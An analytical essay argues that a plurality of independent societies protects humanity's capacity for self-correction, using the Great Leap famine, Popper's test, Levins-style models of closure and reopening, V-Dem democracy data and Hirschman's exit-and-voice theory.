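# Many Independent Societies as a Safeguard When One Can No Longer Correct Itself

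## The capacity for correction and the argument for many independent societies

The argument for many independent societies holds that humanity is safer under many governments than under one, because any society can lose the means to notice and undo its own mistakes. If that happens while other societies stay healthy, people can move to them, those who remain can compare their lives with those elsewhere, and outside governments can press the failing society to change. Versions of the idea appear in the theory of federalism, in economics and in the study of rivalry between states. Writers on the very long-term future have given it renewed importance because they worry about mistakes that no later generation could reverse.

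### A society that stopped correcting itself

In 1958 the Chinese Communist Party began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise quickly and move peasants into large communes. By the end of that year the leadership knew that parts of it were failing. The party's official verdict on the period, the *Resolution on Certain Questions in the History of our Party* (1981), records that Mao Zedong and his colleagues kept correcting the errors they recognised until the early part of a leadership meeting at Lushan in July 1959. There the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent Mao a private letter criticising the inflated harvest reports and the losses. Mao circulated the letter, turned the meeting against Peng and launched a party-wide struggle against "Right opportunism". Peng lost his post. According to the resolution, the attack gravely undermined democracy inside the party and cut short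 the correction of errors, which prolonged their effects. Time's *No Dissent* is a first-person account of expecting the Central Committee to amend the radical policies and watching it do the opposite.

The state collected that year's grain about three months after the Lushan meeting ended, and deaths peaked the following spring. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, give a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths and find that the countryside as a whole still held almost three times the food needed to prevent mass starvation. Officials had fixed each region's deliveries in advance from past harvests and could not easily lower them when the real harvest fell short. The more productive regions, where output dropped furthest, therefore gave up too much grain, and more of their people died. The economists estimate that this rule explains 32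 to 43 per cent of the deaths. They blame its rigidity on weak administration as well as political tension, so a freer debate at Lushan would probably not have saved everyone.

In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) argued that the defective policies behind China's famine went uncorrected for three full years because the country had no opposition parties in parliament, no free press and no multiparty elections. India was in many ways doing worse economically but had no famine after independence. Sen's general rule that no independent democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a substantial famine is open to dispute. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) challenges it with the Bihar famine of 1966–67, in democratic India, and objects that it rests partly on a priori assumptions about human motivation. The argument from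 China needs only the weaker claim that a government facing open criticism would have found it much harder to continue such policies for three years.

### Popper's test and what belongs with it

A society's *capacity for correction* is its ability to detect its mistakes, criticise them openly, remove those responsible without violence and reverse course. *Closure* is the loss of that capacity. *Reopening* is its return, from inside or under outside influence.

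In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) complained that political theory from Plato to Marx had asked who should rule. He wanted to ask instead the practical question of how people can constitute a state so that they can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. In *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987), an essay for Der Spiegel, he sorted all states by whether they pass this well-known test, and thought it unimportant what they call themselves. He did not suppose that majorities are usually right. Part of the benefit of being able to remove rulers comes before any vote, since a government that can lose office has a strong incentive to keep people content.

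Removing rulers does little good on its own. Voters who never hear criticism cannot tell whom to dismiss, and new rulers who cannot undo the old policy leave the mistake in place. *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib's defence of markets and democracy for the far future, therefore pairs the bloodless removal of rulers with the reversal of bad policies, so that every policy stays provisional. It argues that voters need only notice that things are going badly, without having to recognise the best policy beforehand. But noticing depends on free reporting and argument. Popper's politics grew largely out of his view of scientific method, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, and in science errors come to light through criticism.

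China's later record shows what happens when a society can reverse a policy but cannot remove its leader. From the winter of 1960 the leadership reversed much of its rural policy. In January 1962 a conference of 7,000 people reviewed the Leap, and the economy recovered. But nobody could vote Mao out, and by the Chinese Communist Party's own account the same errors kept growing in politics and culture until they culminated in the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976. By Popper's test China had been closed well before the Lushan meeting, which destroyed criticism within the ruling party. That criticism was a poor substitute for the power to remove leaders, but the harm done by losing it suggests that closure is a matter of degree.

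Popper thought that within one state, two large parties allowed better correction than many small ones, because a coalition spreads responsibility so thinly that voters cannot hold anyone to account. Having many societies avoids this problem, since each has a government that answers for its own record. Thousand Nations' *Karl Popper and the Really, Really Open Society* (2012) moves toward this idea by taking the philosopher William Bartley's programme for exposing policies and traditional practices to the fullest possible examination and extending it to whole political systems and social orders. If those also need testing, a single society is poorly suited to testing them, however democratic it is, because it can live under only one order at a time.

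### Polities and degrees of independence

A *polity* is a society with its own government, whether a state, a member of a federation or a future settlement in space. A polity is *independent* to the extent that others cannot decide its course for it. That can be true in one respect and false in another:

- Legal independence means that no outside body can overrule its laws or dismiss its government. India lacked this in 1943, the year of its last famine under British rule, when the government responsible did not answer to Indian voters.
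- Military independence means that it can hold its territory without a protector's consent. Japan had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.
- Economic independence means that it can withstand the loss of other polities' trade and credit. China in 1960 was legally sovereign, yet its leaders later listed the Soviet Union's cancellation of contracts among the causes of their economic crisis.
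- Informational independence means that its people form their judgements from sources that no other polity controls.

Members of a federation usually have some legal independence but no army. Goldstein and Salib imagine a similar arrangement across many planets, some almost wholly self-governing, under common rules that grow weaker as they cover more territory. The argument requires more independence for some dangers than for others. A province with its own newspapers and courts may be able to resist a bad economic policy from the capital but not the capital's soldiers.

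### Three things that plurality might protect

If one of many independent societies closes, the others might protect its people by giving them refuge or by making their government relent in time. They might lead that society to reopen, perhaps a generation later. They might also preserve humanity's overall capacity for correction, which lasts as long as some society can still find errors, argue about them openly and act on what it learns.

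The Great Leap famine shows that humanity as a whole can keep its capacity for correction while people inside one society starve. In 1960 India and many other countries had elections and an opposition press, which the Chinese disaster did not impair. Scholars abroad could later work out what had gone wrong, as Meng and colleagues did from universities in Australia and the United States. But none of this got food to Chinese villagers. The government prevented peasants from migrating and banned private stores of grain, so most of them could eat only what the communal kitchen served, and they starved when it ran out. In the late 1950s China also exported roughly 2 per cent of its grain to other countries, partly in exchange for industrial equipment.

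China regained some of its capacity for correction. In 1981, twenty-two years after Lushan, the Chinese Communist Party called its resolution against Peng entirely wrong and held Mao chiefly responsible for the errors of that decade. But the ruling party wrote that judgement, and no electorate could act on it. This counts as reopening if policy reversal is enough, but not under Popper's test.

### The argument in five premises

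The case for plurality as a safeguard rests on five claims:

1. Any society may close, including one that is now open.
2. Closures do not all come from one cause.
3. Open societies survive beside closed ones and influence them.
4. Closed societies cannot conquer or convert all the rest.
5. Openness spreads to closed societies faster than open societies close.

Popper saw no way for a constitution to guarantee that a society never closes. If one could, humanity could safely adopt it everywhere, even under a single world government, and would need no spare society. The Athenians already knew that a popular vote could give a leader tyrannical powers, people have since voted dictatorships into being, and a rule that requires a two-thirds majority for such a change still allows it. Project Syndicate's *democracy without democrats* raises a related problem, that voters may peacefully remove from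 office the people who believe in democracy. Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful, and count regular elections, separated powers and individual rights as mechanisms that stop any one institution from becoming dominant. These mechanisms are a reason to think closure unlikely in a liberal state, but a low probability is not enough over long periods. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) explain why in *AGI and Lock-in*, a study of how artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any task a person can) might make institutions last. A society with some fixed chance each year of entering a state that it never leaves should be expected to enter one eventually.

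The claim about separate causes draws on the idea of *redundancy*, which means having several units that can do the same job, so that if one fails, the others can still do it. If one ideology or one technology can close every society at once, a hundred societies protect humanity no better than one. Closures that share a cause, or that spread from one society to another, are called *correlated closure*.

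The argument needs open societies both to survive and to influence closed ones. They must survive to have any influence, but they could also survive without influencing anyone. In that case, they would keep humanity's capacity for correction alive but leave the closed societies as they were. As an example of influence, *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because visibly richer and happier societies existed abroad.

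If a closed society can conquer or convert the others, adding societies increases the risk instead of reducing it, because each one is another possible conqueror and a single success is enough to end the independence of the rest. A defender of the argument therefore has to show that aggression usually fails or that the remaining societies combine against it, since neither follows from the number of societies alone.

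The long-run outcome depends on how quickly open societies close compared with how quickly closed ones reopen. If closed societies never reopened, any steady rate of closure, however slow, would eventually leave no open ones. If they reopen, but more slowly than open societies close, most societies end up closed, and each remaining open society matters more.

These claims are in tension, because societies that have little to do with each other are less likely to close for the same reason but also have few ways to influence each other. Trade, broadcasting and migration can bring openness into a closed society, but they can also spread its bad ideas. Even if all five claims are true, they guarantee little for the people inside a closed society, because they don't specify how quickly help will arrive, and a famine can run its course in three years. Those people need either outside influence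 that works quickly or a border they can cross, which is why *exit* (leaving a society, or moving one's money or work out of it) matters alongside *voice* (trying to change it from within).

### Why correction has to last

Someone who knew what the perfect society looked like might accept losing the capacity for correction once humanity had reached it, but people who reject any fixed end state cannot. The writer Kevin Kelly hopes for what he calls *protopia*, a condition that is a little better today than it was yesterday. In *Slouching towards Protopia*, he adds that it contains as many new problems as new benefits. Big Think illustrates the idea with a world that improves by 1 per cent a year, which nobody would notice at first but everybody would once it had compounded. The compounding depends on people continuing to find and fix the new problems, so a protopia that could no longer correct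 itself would keep whichever problems it had when it lost that ability.

The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), rejects utopian blueprints because each generation's perfect society has looked dreadful to its descendants. He also finds protopia, which he links to Popper's "piecemeal engineering", too short-sighted when many huge problems arrive together. He proposes *viatopia* instead, an intermediate state from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Its likely features, he says, include keeping many futures possible, arranging debate so that better arguments win over time, and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

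Goldstein and Salib suspect that such a target could still tempt people to give up correction. MacAskill's formal version requires a society whose expected value is at least half that of the best feasible outcome. Suppose that a well-meaning group could seize power with a 20 per cent chance of reaching exactly half and would otherwise achieve nothing, while ordinary liberal government would reach 45 per cent for certain. The seizure is worth 10 per cent on average, yet only it could meet the threshold. MacAskill's wish to keep many futures possible counts against the gamble, but the threshold alone does not.

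All these writers want to avoid the wrong kind of *lock-in*. *AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in as happening at a particular time if some important feature of the long-run future is notably uncertain beforehand, and afterwards a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. Toby Ord's earlier definition, in *The Precipice* (2020), spoke of key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid that wording because it requires them to say who would be doing the changing, which is hard if the beings in charge come into existence already disliking the change. They concede that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has reflected at length and would still listen to a new argument.

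Closure and lock-in can occur separately. Nazi Germany was closed, but foreign armies ended the "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. A society might also lock in its capacity for correction, by ensuring that its institutions can change only through a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection. Even plurality could become permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* counts it as a lock-in event if independent groups spread through space in different directions until global coordination is no longer possible. The greatest threat to correction is a closed society with no outsiders left to defeat it or shame it by example. A closed *singleton*, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, would be such a society, and Finnveden and his co-authors argue that advanced AI would make its permanence technically feasible. Goldstein and Salib reply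 that no entity has ever held the uncontested dominance this requires, and that whether one could arise depends more on institutions than on technology.

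## Redundancy and the chance that every society closes

This section uses simple arithmetic to show how much redundancy many independent societies provide, and how that changes when closures share a cause, when a closed society can attack its neighbours, and when closed societies can reopen. The probabilities are illustrative rather than estimated.

### Ten societies in one century

Suppose that each of ten societies has a 20 per cent chance of closing within a century, independently of the others. The chance that all ten close is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. The chance that all ten stay open is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, so there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one closes, and on average two do. In this example, having many societies almost guarantees that humanity keeps some capacity for correction, but it does not lower any one society's risk of closing.

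Now add a 2 per cent chance of some event that closes all ten at once, such as a world war, an ideology that appeals everywhere or a fault in AI systems on which every government relies. The total risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2^10, which is 2 per cent for all practical purposes and almost 200,000 times the earlier figure. The shared cause dominates long before there are ten societies:

| Number of societies | Chance that all close, separate causes only | Chance that all close, with a 2% shared cause added |
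|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.00% |

After the fifth society, adding more barely reduces the chance that every society closes. Halving the risk they all share would halve that chance, so the correlation between societies matters more than their number.

Risks can be correlated even without a single catastrophe. Suppose one century in five is bad, perhaps because of a long depression, and each society's risk of closing is 60 per cent in a bad century and 10 per cent in any other. Each society's average risk is still 20 per cent, so its own history would look no different. But the chance that all ten close together rises from one in ten million to about one in 800, nearly all of it from the bad centuries. An observer who knew only how often individual societies close could misjudge the collective risk by a factor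 of more than ten thousand.

### When a closed society can conquer the rest

These sums hold only if a closed society leaves the others alone. Let q be the chance that a closed society goes on to conquer or convert all the rest. Each society then has a 0.2q chance of closing and then taking over the rest, and the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − (1 − 0.2q)^10. At q = 5 per cent the risk is 9.6 per cent. At q = 20 per cent it is 34 per cent, well above the 20 per cent for a single world society. The two arrangements are equally risky when q is about 11 per cent, and above that ten societies are riskier than one.

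Adding societies makes this problem worse if q stays the same. The break-even q is roughly 1.1 divided by the number of societies, or about 53 per cent for two societies and 1 per cent for a hundred. Even at q = 5 per cent, a world of 23 such societies is more dangerous than a world with one.

But each of a hundred small societies would be less formidable than each of ten large ones. Suppose instead that a closed society's chance of conquering the world equals its share of the world's power, which is 10 per cent for each of ten equals and 1 per cent for each of a hundred. The total risk is then about 18 per cent in both cases, compared with 20 per cent for a single society, so dividing power more finely gains almost nothing by itself. Having many societies makes the world much safer only if an aggressor's chance of success is well below its share of power, either because the other societies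 combine against it or because territory is easier to hold than to take.

The formula also treats each attempt at conquest as independent of the others. Closed societies might lower the risk by obstructing one another, or raise it by forming an alliance. A conqueror that absorbs one neighbour also becomes stronger for its attack on the next.

### Closing and reopening over time

Both calculations treat a century as a single draw and never let a closed society reopen. The ecologist Richard Levins devised a model in 1969 that can drop these assumptions. He was studying insect pests that live in scattered fields. The insects in one field may die out, and insects from other fields may later recolonise it, so the species can persist even though no single population is safe. *How Levins' dynamics emerges from a Ricker metapopulation model on the brink* (2013) gives his equation as:

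dp/dt = c·p(1 − p) − e·p

In the original, p is the fraction of patches the species occupies, c the colonisation rate and e the local extinction rate. To adapt it to politics, let p be the share of societies that are open and e the rate at which open societies close on their own. Through contact, open societies reopen closed ones at a rate r, and closed societies close open ones at a rate s. Both effects are proportional to p(1 − p), which measures how often open and closed societies are in contact, so they combine into a single net rate, c = r − s.

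The open share stops changing when the two terms of the equation are equal, which happens at p = 1 − e/c. With a reopening rate of 0.05 a year, a rate of 0.02 for the spread of closure and an unprompted closure rate of 0.01, c is 0.03 and the open share settles at two thirds. Individual societies still close and reopen at that point. An open society has about a 1.7 per cent chance of closing each year, and a closed society has about a 3.3 per cent chance of reopening, so it stays closed for 30 years on average.

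The result is very sensitive to the reopening rate, r. If r falls from 0.05 to 0.04, the open share settles at a half, and at 0.035 it settles at a third. At 0.03, c is no larger than e, and openness eventually disappears unless the rates change again. The same happens if the original rate is halved to 0.025, but the decline would be slow enough for people to mistake it for a temporary setback. Starting from two thirds, the open share would still be about 32 per cent after a century and 17 per cent after two.

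### Why "all closed" is a trap

Both terms of Levins's equation contain p, so once p reaches zero, it stays there. In ecology, this means that no insects remain to recolonise any field. In politics, a world with one open society left can recover at the right rates. Once that society closes, there is no open neighbour for the others to imitate, flee to or fear, so if closed societies reopen only under outside influence, none of them ever will.

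The trap disappears if closed societies sometimes reopen without outside help. Ecologists have a similar idea in *propagule rain*, a steady supply of colonists from outside the system, which *Generalizing the Levins metapopulation model to time varying colonization and extinction rates* (2025) lists among the known extensions of the model. If each closed society has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of reopening by itself, then in the earlier case where openness was dying out, the open share settles at about 15 per cent instead of zero. Even a very weak internal source of reopening therefore keeps openness from dying out in the model, so it matters a great deal whether a future government could suppress every such source.

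The equation leaves out chance. It treats the share of open societies as changing smoothly, as if there were infinitely many, but ten societies can all happen to be closed at the same moment. *Metapopulation dynamics on the brink of extinction* (2011) points out that a finite set of habitat patches has no stable equilibrium in which the population persists. With the favourable rates above, no unaided reopening and seven of ten societies open at the start, it takes about 1,000 years on average until all ten are closed at once. With twenty societies, about two thirds of them open at the start, it takes about 6,600 years.

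Adding societies therefore helps more in this model than in the one-century table, because closed societies have time to reopen before the last open one closes. But correlation again limits the benefit. If a shared cause had a 2 per cent chance per century of closing every society, it would do so about once every 5,000 years on average, and adding a thousand more societies would not delay it.

Real rates of closing and reopening also change from decade to decade. *Generalizing the Levins metapopulation model* shows that when rates vary, persistence depends on the long-run averages of extinction minus colonisation, so a bad generation need not be fatal if good ones outweigh it. This conclusion is more reliable for many societies than for ten, since a long enough bad period could close all ten before conditions improved.

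Barbour (2005), in *Asymptotic behavior of a metapopulation model*, identifies two major weaknesses in Levins's approach: it assumes that every patch affects every other equally, and that all patches are identical and either occupied or empty. Both are serious for politics, because Norway matters more to Sweden than to Peru, the closure of a great power does more harm than the closure of a small island, and closure is a matter of degree. A third simplification is that e is constant. Ecologists speak of a *rescue effect* when immigrants keep a struggling population from dying out, and *The emergence of the rescue effect from the interaction of local stochastic* (2014) describes models in which a patch's risk of extinction depends on how many other patches are occupied. Open neighbours may similarly help a society to stay open as well as to reopen.

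### Whether neighbours close and reopen together

Political scientists can test the assumption of independence against long records of democracy. In *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization*, Gleditsch and Ward (2006) used a scale of political institutions that covers independent states from the early nineteenth century. They found that since 1815 a randomly chosen country has had about a 75 per cent chance of being a democracy if most of its neighbours were democracies, compared with 14 per cent if most were not.

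Clustering alone does not show that countries influence one another, because rich countries tend to border rich countries and wealth may help to sustain democracy. Gleditsch and Ward therefore estimated the yearly chance that a country would change from democracy to autocracy or back, given its regime the year before. They counted all states within 500 kilometres as neighbours, and controlled for income, economic growth, civil war, years of peace and the worldwide share of democracies. Their main analysis covers 1951 to 1998 and has 6,159 observations. A longer analysis goes back to 1875 and uses energy consumption in place of income.

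The influence of neighbours remained. For a middle-income autocracy at peace, the chance of becoming a democracy in a given year was well below 1.5 per cent when few of its neighbours were democracies, and above 10 per cent when more than three quarters were. At 10 per cent a year, an autocracy has less than a 60 per cent chance of lasting five more years. A recent transition next door raised the chance further. The estimates also imply that democratic neighbours make an existing democracy less likely to break down, which is the political counterpart of the rescue effect. (One sentence in the article states the opposite, but the negative coefficient in its results means a lower risk.)

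Brinks and Coppedge (2006), in *Diffusion is No Illusion*, also found that influence from other countries and global trends affect regime change. Their results held up when they corrected for problems of measurement, selection and spatial correlation that could have been mistaken for diffusion. Neither study is an experiment, so an unmeasured regional cause could still explain part of the pattern. But both teams tried to rule out the obvious alternatives and still found the effect, so full independence between societies is hard to defend.

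The adapted Levins model assumes that the influence of open societies grows in proportion to their number. In Gleditsch and Ward's data, the effect is small until about half of a country's neighbours are democracies and then rises steeply, which makes the trap worse. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that a closed society's yearly chance of reopening is 0.05 × p², where p is the share of societies that are open, that closure does not spread, and that open societies close at 1 per cent a year. The open share then settles at about 72 per cent if it starts above 28 per cent and falls to zero if it starts below, so a world could become trapped while more than a quarter of its societies were still open.

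Some autocracies have nonetheless become democracies while surrounded by other autocracies, so closed societies have sometimes reopened without nearby help. About 5 per cent of states were democracies in 1816, but by the end of the 1990s democracies outnumbered autocracies. Gleditsch and Ward also found that democracies became less likely to break down the longer they lasted, but that how long a country had gone without democracy made no clear difference to its chance of becoming democratic. If this still holds, a society that has long been closed is no less likely to reopen than one that closed recently. However, there were always democracies somewhere in the world during this period, so the record does not show how autocracies would have fared without any.

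### Waves of democracy and autocracy

The political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed that democracy advances and retreats in worldwide waves. According to Re: Russia's summary, Staffan Lindberg, who founded the research project Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), dates the first retreat from the mid-1920s to the early 1940s and the second from the early 1960s to the late 1970s. He dates the start of the third to the late 1990s and considers it ongoing.

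V-Dem asks thousands of country experts to rate political institutions, and combines the ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its latest annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts a country as *autocratising* or *democratising* when small yearly changes in its index of electoral democracy add up to a fall or rise of more than 0.1. Between 2005 and 2025, the number of autocratising countries rose from 12 to 44, while the number of democratising countries fell from 27 to 18. The number of democratising countries had peaked at 73 in 1992, just after the end of the Cold War.

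Swings this large would not occur if countries declined independently of one another and their risks stayed the same. If about 28 of the 179 countries in V-Dem's classification were typically in decline, the count would then fall between roughly 18 and 38 about 95 per cent of the time. It was below that range in 2005 and above it in 2025. Either the countries influenced one another or something changed the risk for many of them at once.

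These findings concern democracy, which overlaps with the capacity for correction but is not the same thing. V-Dem's electoral index covers freedom of expression and association as well as elections, so it captures much of what lets a society find and remove its mistakes. But a country can become an autocracy without fully closing by Popper's test. Zambia had been an *electoral autocracy* (a state that holds multiparty elections without enough freedom or fairness to count as a democracy) for eight years when its voters replaced their president in 2021. Mauritius fell into the same category in 2023 and changed its government by election the next year.

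Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, though the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95 because some countries lie close to the boundary. Of the autocracies, 35 were *closed autocracies*, which hold no multiparty election for the executive, up from 22 in 2019. One can argue from these figures that most autocracies keep some means of correction, but also that the category with the fewest such means is growing fastest.

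The report also gives rough evidence on whether countries now close faster than they reopen. Of the 44 autocratising countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of these have since become autocracies. Eight of the other 13 joined the list only in the past two years, so their decline may have further to go. Of the 18 democratising countries, 10 began as autocracies, and seven of these have become democracies. Nord and colleagues describe this as a 70 per cent success rate, but it covers only improvements that are still under way. Countries whose improvement failed are no longer in the group, and may now be among the 20 autocratising countries whose decline began soon after a period of democratisation. Comparing the 15 losses with the seven gains is more informative, and suggests that countries are currently closing faster than they reopen.

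Some researchers doubt that the decline is this severe. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* argues that earlier claims of a worldwide decline were overstated because disappointed observers mistook the end of democracy's expansion for a retreat. Expert ratings also make independence harder to test. If experts in many countries become gloomier at the same time, the countries' scores will fall together even where institutions have not changed.

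The size of the retreat also depends on how it is measured. According to Re: Russia, no reverse wave has ever taken the world back to where the preceding advance began. That fits V-Dem's average across countries, which has fallen only to its 1995 level. Weighted by population, however, democracy is back to its 1978 level, and almost all the gains since the Portuguese revolution of 1974 are gone. About 74 per cent of people live in autocracies. Weighted by economic output, democracy is at its lowest level in over 50 years. If large and rich societies influence their neighbours more than small ones do, a simple count of open societies overstates the safeguard's strength.

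### Contagion or a common cause

A wave of closures could arise because one event strikes many countries or because change spreads from one country to the next. Distance, separate news sources and different institutions may slow change that spreads, but they give less protection against an event that strikes every country directly.

In *Inexorable Force or Dying Wave*, Randahl (2025) tested whether spread between countries could by itself produce waves of democratic advance and retreat. He ran 1,000 simulations of the period from the late eighteenth century to 2023. In them, countries become more or less democratic at random, change fastest just after a change of regime and more slowly as the new regime ages, and respond to changes in their region and the world. Waves appeared even though he left out economic, technological and demographic trends. Measured by the world's average level of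 democracy, the median run produced five advances and five retreats, compared with three advances and four retreats in the historical record.

About 31 per cent of the runs contained a retreat after 2000, but only 1.4 per cent contained one as deep as the real one. Randahl concludes that the present decline is rare but plausible under a stable process. It is as reasonable to take the 1.4 per cent as a hint that something other than a stable process produced the decline. He tested whether the data rule out a stable process, and failing to rule it out is weaker than confirming it. When the same model was projected forward, democracy did not regain its 2010 peak before 2100 in 34 per cent of runs, which weakens the expectation that openness will recover by itself.

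Past waves have nevertheless been partial. Even after the longest retreat V-Dem has recorded, nearly half of all countries are still democracies, including every country in Western Europe and North America, although the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025. This is far too much correlation for the figure of one in ten million to hold, but far less than we would see from a cause that closed every society at once.

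Two centuries of data are not enough to estimate the chance that every society closes. Democracies have existed throughout that period, but even if the risk of losing them all were 50 per cent a century, there would be a one in four chance of two centuries passing without that happening.

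## Exit and its effect on those who stay

An open society can help people in a closed one by letting them in. Emigration's effect on those who stay is less certain, because it may alarm their government or rid it of critics. The economist Albert Hirschman described both possibilities in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), and most later research on the question uses his terms.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

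Hirschman asked how a declining firm, organisation or state notices its decline and recovers. Customers can stop buying, members can resign and citizens can emigrate. Exit of this kind is quick and needs no organising, but those in charge learn from it only that something is wrong. They can also learn what is wrong if people speak up, which Hirschman called voice, but speaking up takes time and sometimes courage, and each person would rather leave it to somebody else.

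Hirschman began with the puzzle of why the Nigerian railways performed badly even though lorries competed for their freight, which should have forced them to improve. His explanation was that the customers who cared most about good service, and who would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries. The managers did not suffer from the lost business either, because the public treasury covered the railways' losses.

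When a product's quality falls and a better but more expensive alternative exists, the first customers to leave are often those who valued quality most, whereas a price rise first drives away those who barely wanted the product. Hirschman thought that public schools lose their most demanding parents to private schools in this way. A country whose government is failing may similarly lose its journalists, engineers and students first.

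Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and so gives voice time to work. It helps most when it is limited, because a member who would never resign has no threat to make and can be ignored. Hirschman also thought that a declining organisation needs a mixture of alert members, whose departure warns its leaders of the decline, and inert ones, who stay long enough for it to recover.

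Hirschman himself emigrated from Berlin in 1933. In *Can the Refugee Speak?*, Heins (2020) quotes his later remark that the book's true origin may be "a carefully repressed sense of guilt" about the weakened Jewish community that he and other young people left behind. Hirschman added that the guilt seemed intellectually absurd, because by then Jews in Germany had no practical chance of effective voice whether they stayed or left. Exit can therefore weaken voice only in a society where people still have some chance of being heard.

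### When a government gives way

In 2017 the political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder turned Hirschman's argument into a simple game. A government takes something worth 1 from a citizen, such as a freedom or a tax exemption. She can accept the loss and get 0, leave the country and get E, or protest, which lowers her payoff by c. If she protests, the government can return what it took or ignore her. If it ignores her, she can still leave or stay. Her staying is worth L to the government.

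Suppose that leaving would be worse for her than accepting the loss, so that E is below 0. The government can then ignore her protest and keep what it took, and she will still stay. She knows this, so she stays silent to avoid the cost of protesting. Now suppose that E is above 0. If the government ignores her protest, she leaves and it keeps only the 1 that it took. It therefore gives way if L is greater than 1. A successful protest brings her 1 − c, so she protests only if that is more than E.

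Protest therefore works when L > 1 and 0 < E < 1 − c. If the government needs its citizens (L > 1) and protesting costs 0.2 (c), someone whose life abroad would be worth 0.9 (E) leaves. Someone for whom it would be worth 0.5 protests and wins, and someone for whom it would be worth −0.5 says nothing. Voice comes from people with middling prospects abroad, because those with the best prospects leave and those with the worst keep quiet.

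Silence is therefore hard to interpret, since a contented citizen and a trapped one behave alike. The game also shows that a right to leave gives little leverage against a government that does not need its people. This would matter more if machines came to do people's work. The game's main limitation is that it models only one citizen, because one person's departure can change what others believe about their government and each other.

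### Tiebout's towns and whole countries

The most optimistic theory of exit came from the study of local government. The economists Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had argued that no market can settle how much a government should spend on public goods, because people will understate what they want to avoid the tax. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. In his model, a family that values good schools moves to a suburb that spends heavily on them. The more communities there are and the more they differ, the closer each household comes to getting what it wants.

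His model rests on seven assumptions, and most of them fail for whole countries:

| Tiebout's assumption | What happens between countries |
|---|---|
| People are fully mobile and move wherever their fixed preferences are best met | Borders, languages and family ties keep most people where they are |
| They know how communities differ and react to the differences | Closed governments censor news from abroad |
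| They have many communities to choose from | There are about 200 countries, and most people could get into only a few |
| Jobs do not restrict them, because everyone lives on dividends | Most people live on wages, and foreign employers may not accept their qualifications |
| One community's services neither help nor harm another | Wars, pollution and epidemics cross borders |
| Each community has an ideal size, because something such as land is fixed | Politics usually limits immigration long before land does |
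| Communities below that size seek new residents, and those above it try to lose some | Many rich countries turn away willing workers, and some closed ones forbid their people to leave |

Tiebout noted that his argument applied with less force to state governments than to local ones, and moving between the states of a federation is still much easier than moving between countries. He also allowed for places that fill up, such as a seaside town with room on its beach for the 13,000 residents who suit it best. Anyone else who would have chosen the town must accept the next best substitute, and if no similar town exists, the loss may be large. A refugee whom every open country turns away is far worse off, since her next best choice may be the country she fled.

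The model is also limited as a defence of plurality because Tiebout assumed that each community's taxes and services are fixed. He wrote that the economic system "adopts" the towns that attract the right number of residents, while no town adapts to what residents want. People can therefore move away from bad policies without any town correcting those policies. Exit can aid correction only if it also changes what governments do.

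### Two ways that leaving could help

The prospect of exit might help those who stay. Emigrants take their labour, skills and taxes with them, so a government that expects to lose people has a reason to treat them better. Money can leave even faster than people. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu argued that once merchants could move their wealth invisibly through bills of exchange, rulers learned that sudden seizures of property were unprofitable. But owners may move their money to avoid a fair tax as readily as to avoid theft, so capital flight is evidence that a policy has displeased the rich and only poor evidence that the policy is a mistake.

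Emigrants might also sustain criticism from abroad. They can publish what censors at home would ban and tell their families how another society works. A government's fear of losing people can change its behaviour even if nobody hears from the emigrants again, but criticism from abroad has an effect at home only if it reaches people there and they can act on it.

### East Germany in 1989

For most of its history, East Germany seemed to confirm that exit weakens voice. About 2.7 million people left between its founding in 1949 and the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961. After that, the government could still send its critics to the West. In 1976 it stripped the singer Wolf Biermann of his citizenship while he was on tour there, and over the years it released more than 30,000 political prisoners in exchange for West German payments. Polish dissidents had no second Polish state to go to, and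 they built a much stronger opposition at home.

The relationship changed in 1989. On 11 September Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans, and tens of thousands left. Two weeks later, people in Leipzig began to demonstrate. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann records protests there on thirteen consecutive Mondays, from 25 September to 18 December, with the largest crowd, on 6 November, exceeding 300,000. The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

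In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, Hirschman (1993) revised his earlier view that exit and voice were mainly alternatives. In 1989, private emigration and public protest combined to bring down the East German regime. Mass departures showed everyone how many others were dissatisfied, and they shook people who had wanted to stay. Some early demonstrators in Leipzig shouted that they wanted to get out. Others answered that they were staying, which troubled the government more because it had grown used to its critics leaving.

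In *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989*, Mueller questions how separate exit and protest were. She argues that exit is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under authoritarian rule. On this view, leaving together is itself a political statement. Drawing partly on Amnesty International's annual reports, she describes episodes in which East Germans combined escape with protest.

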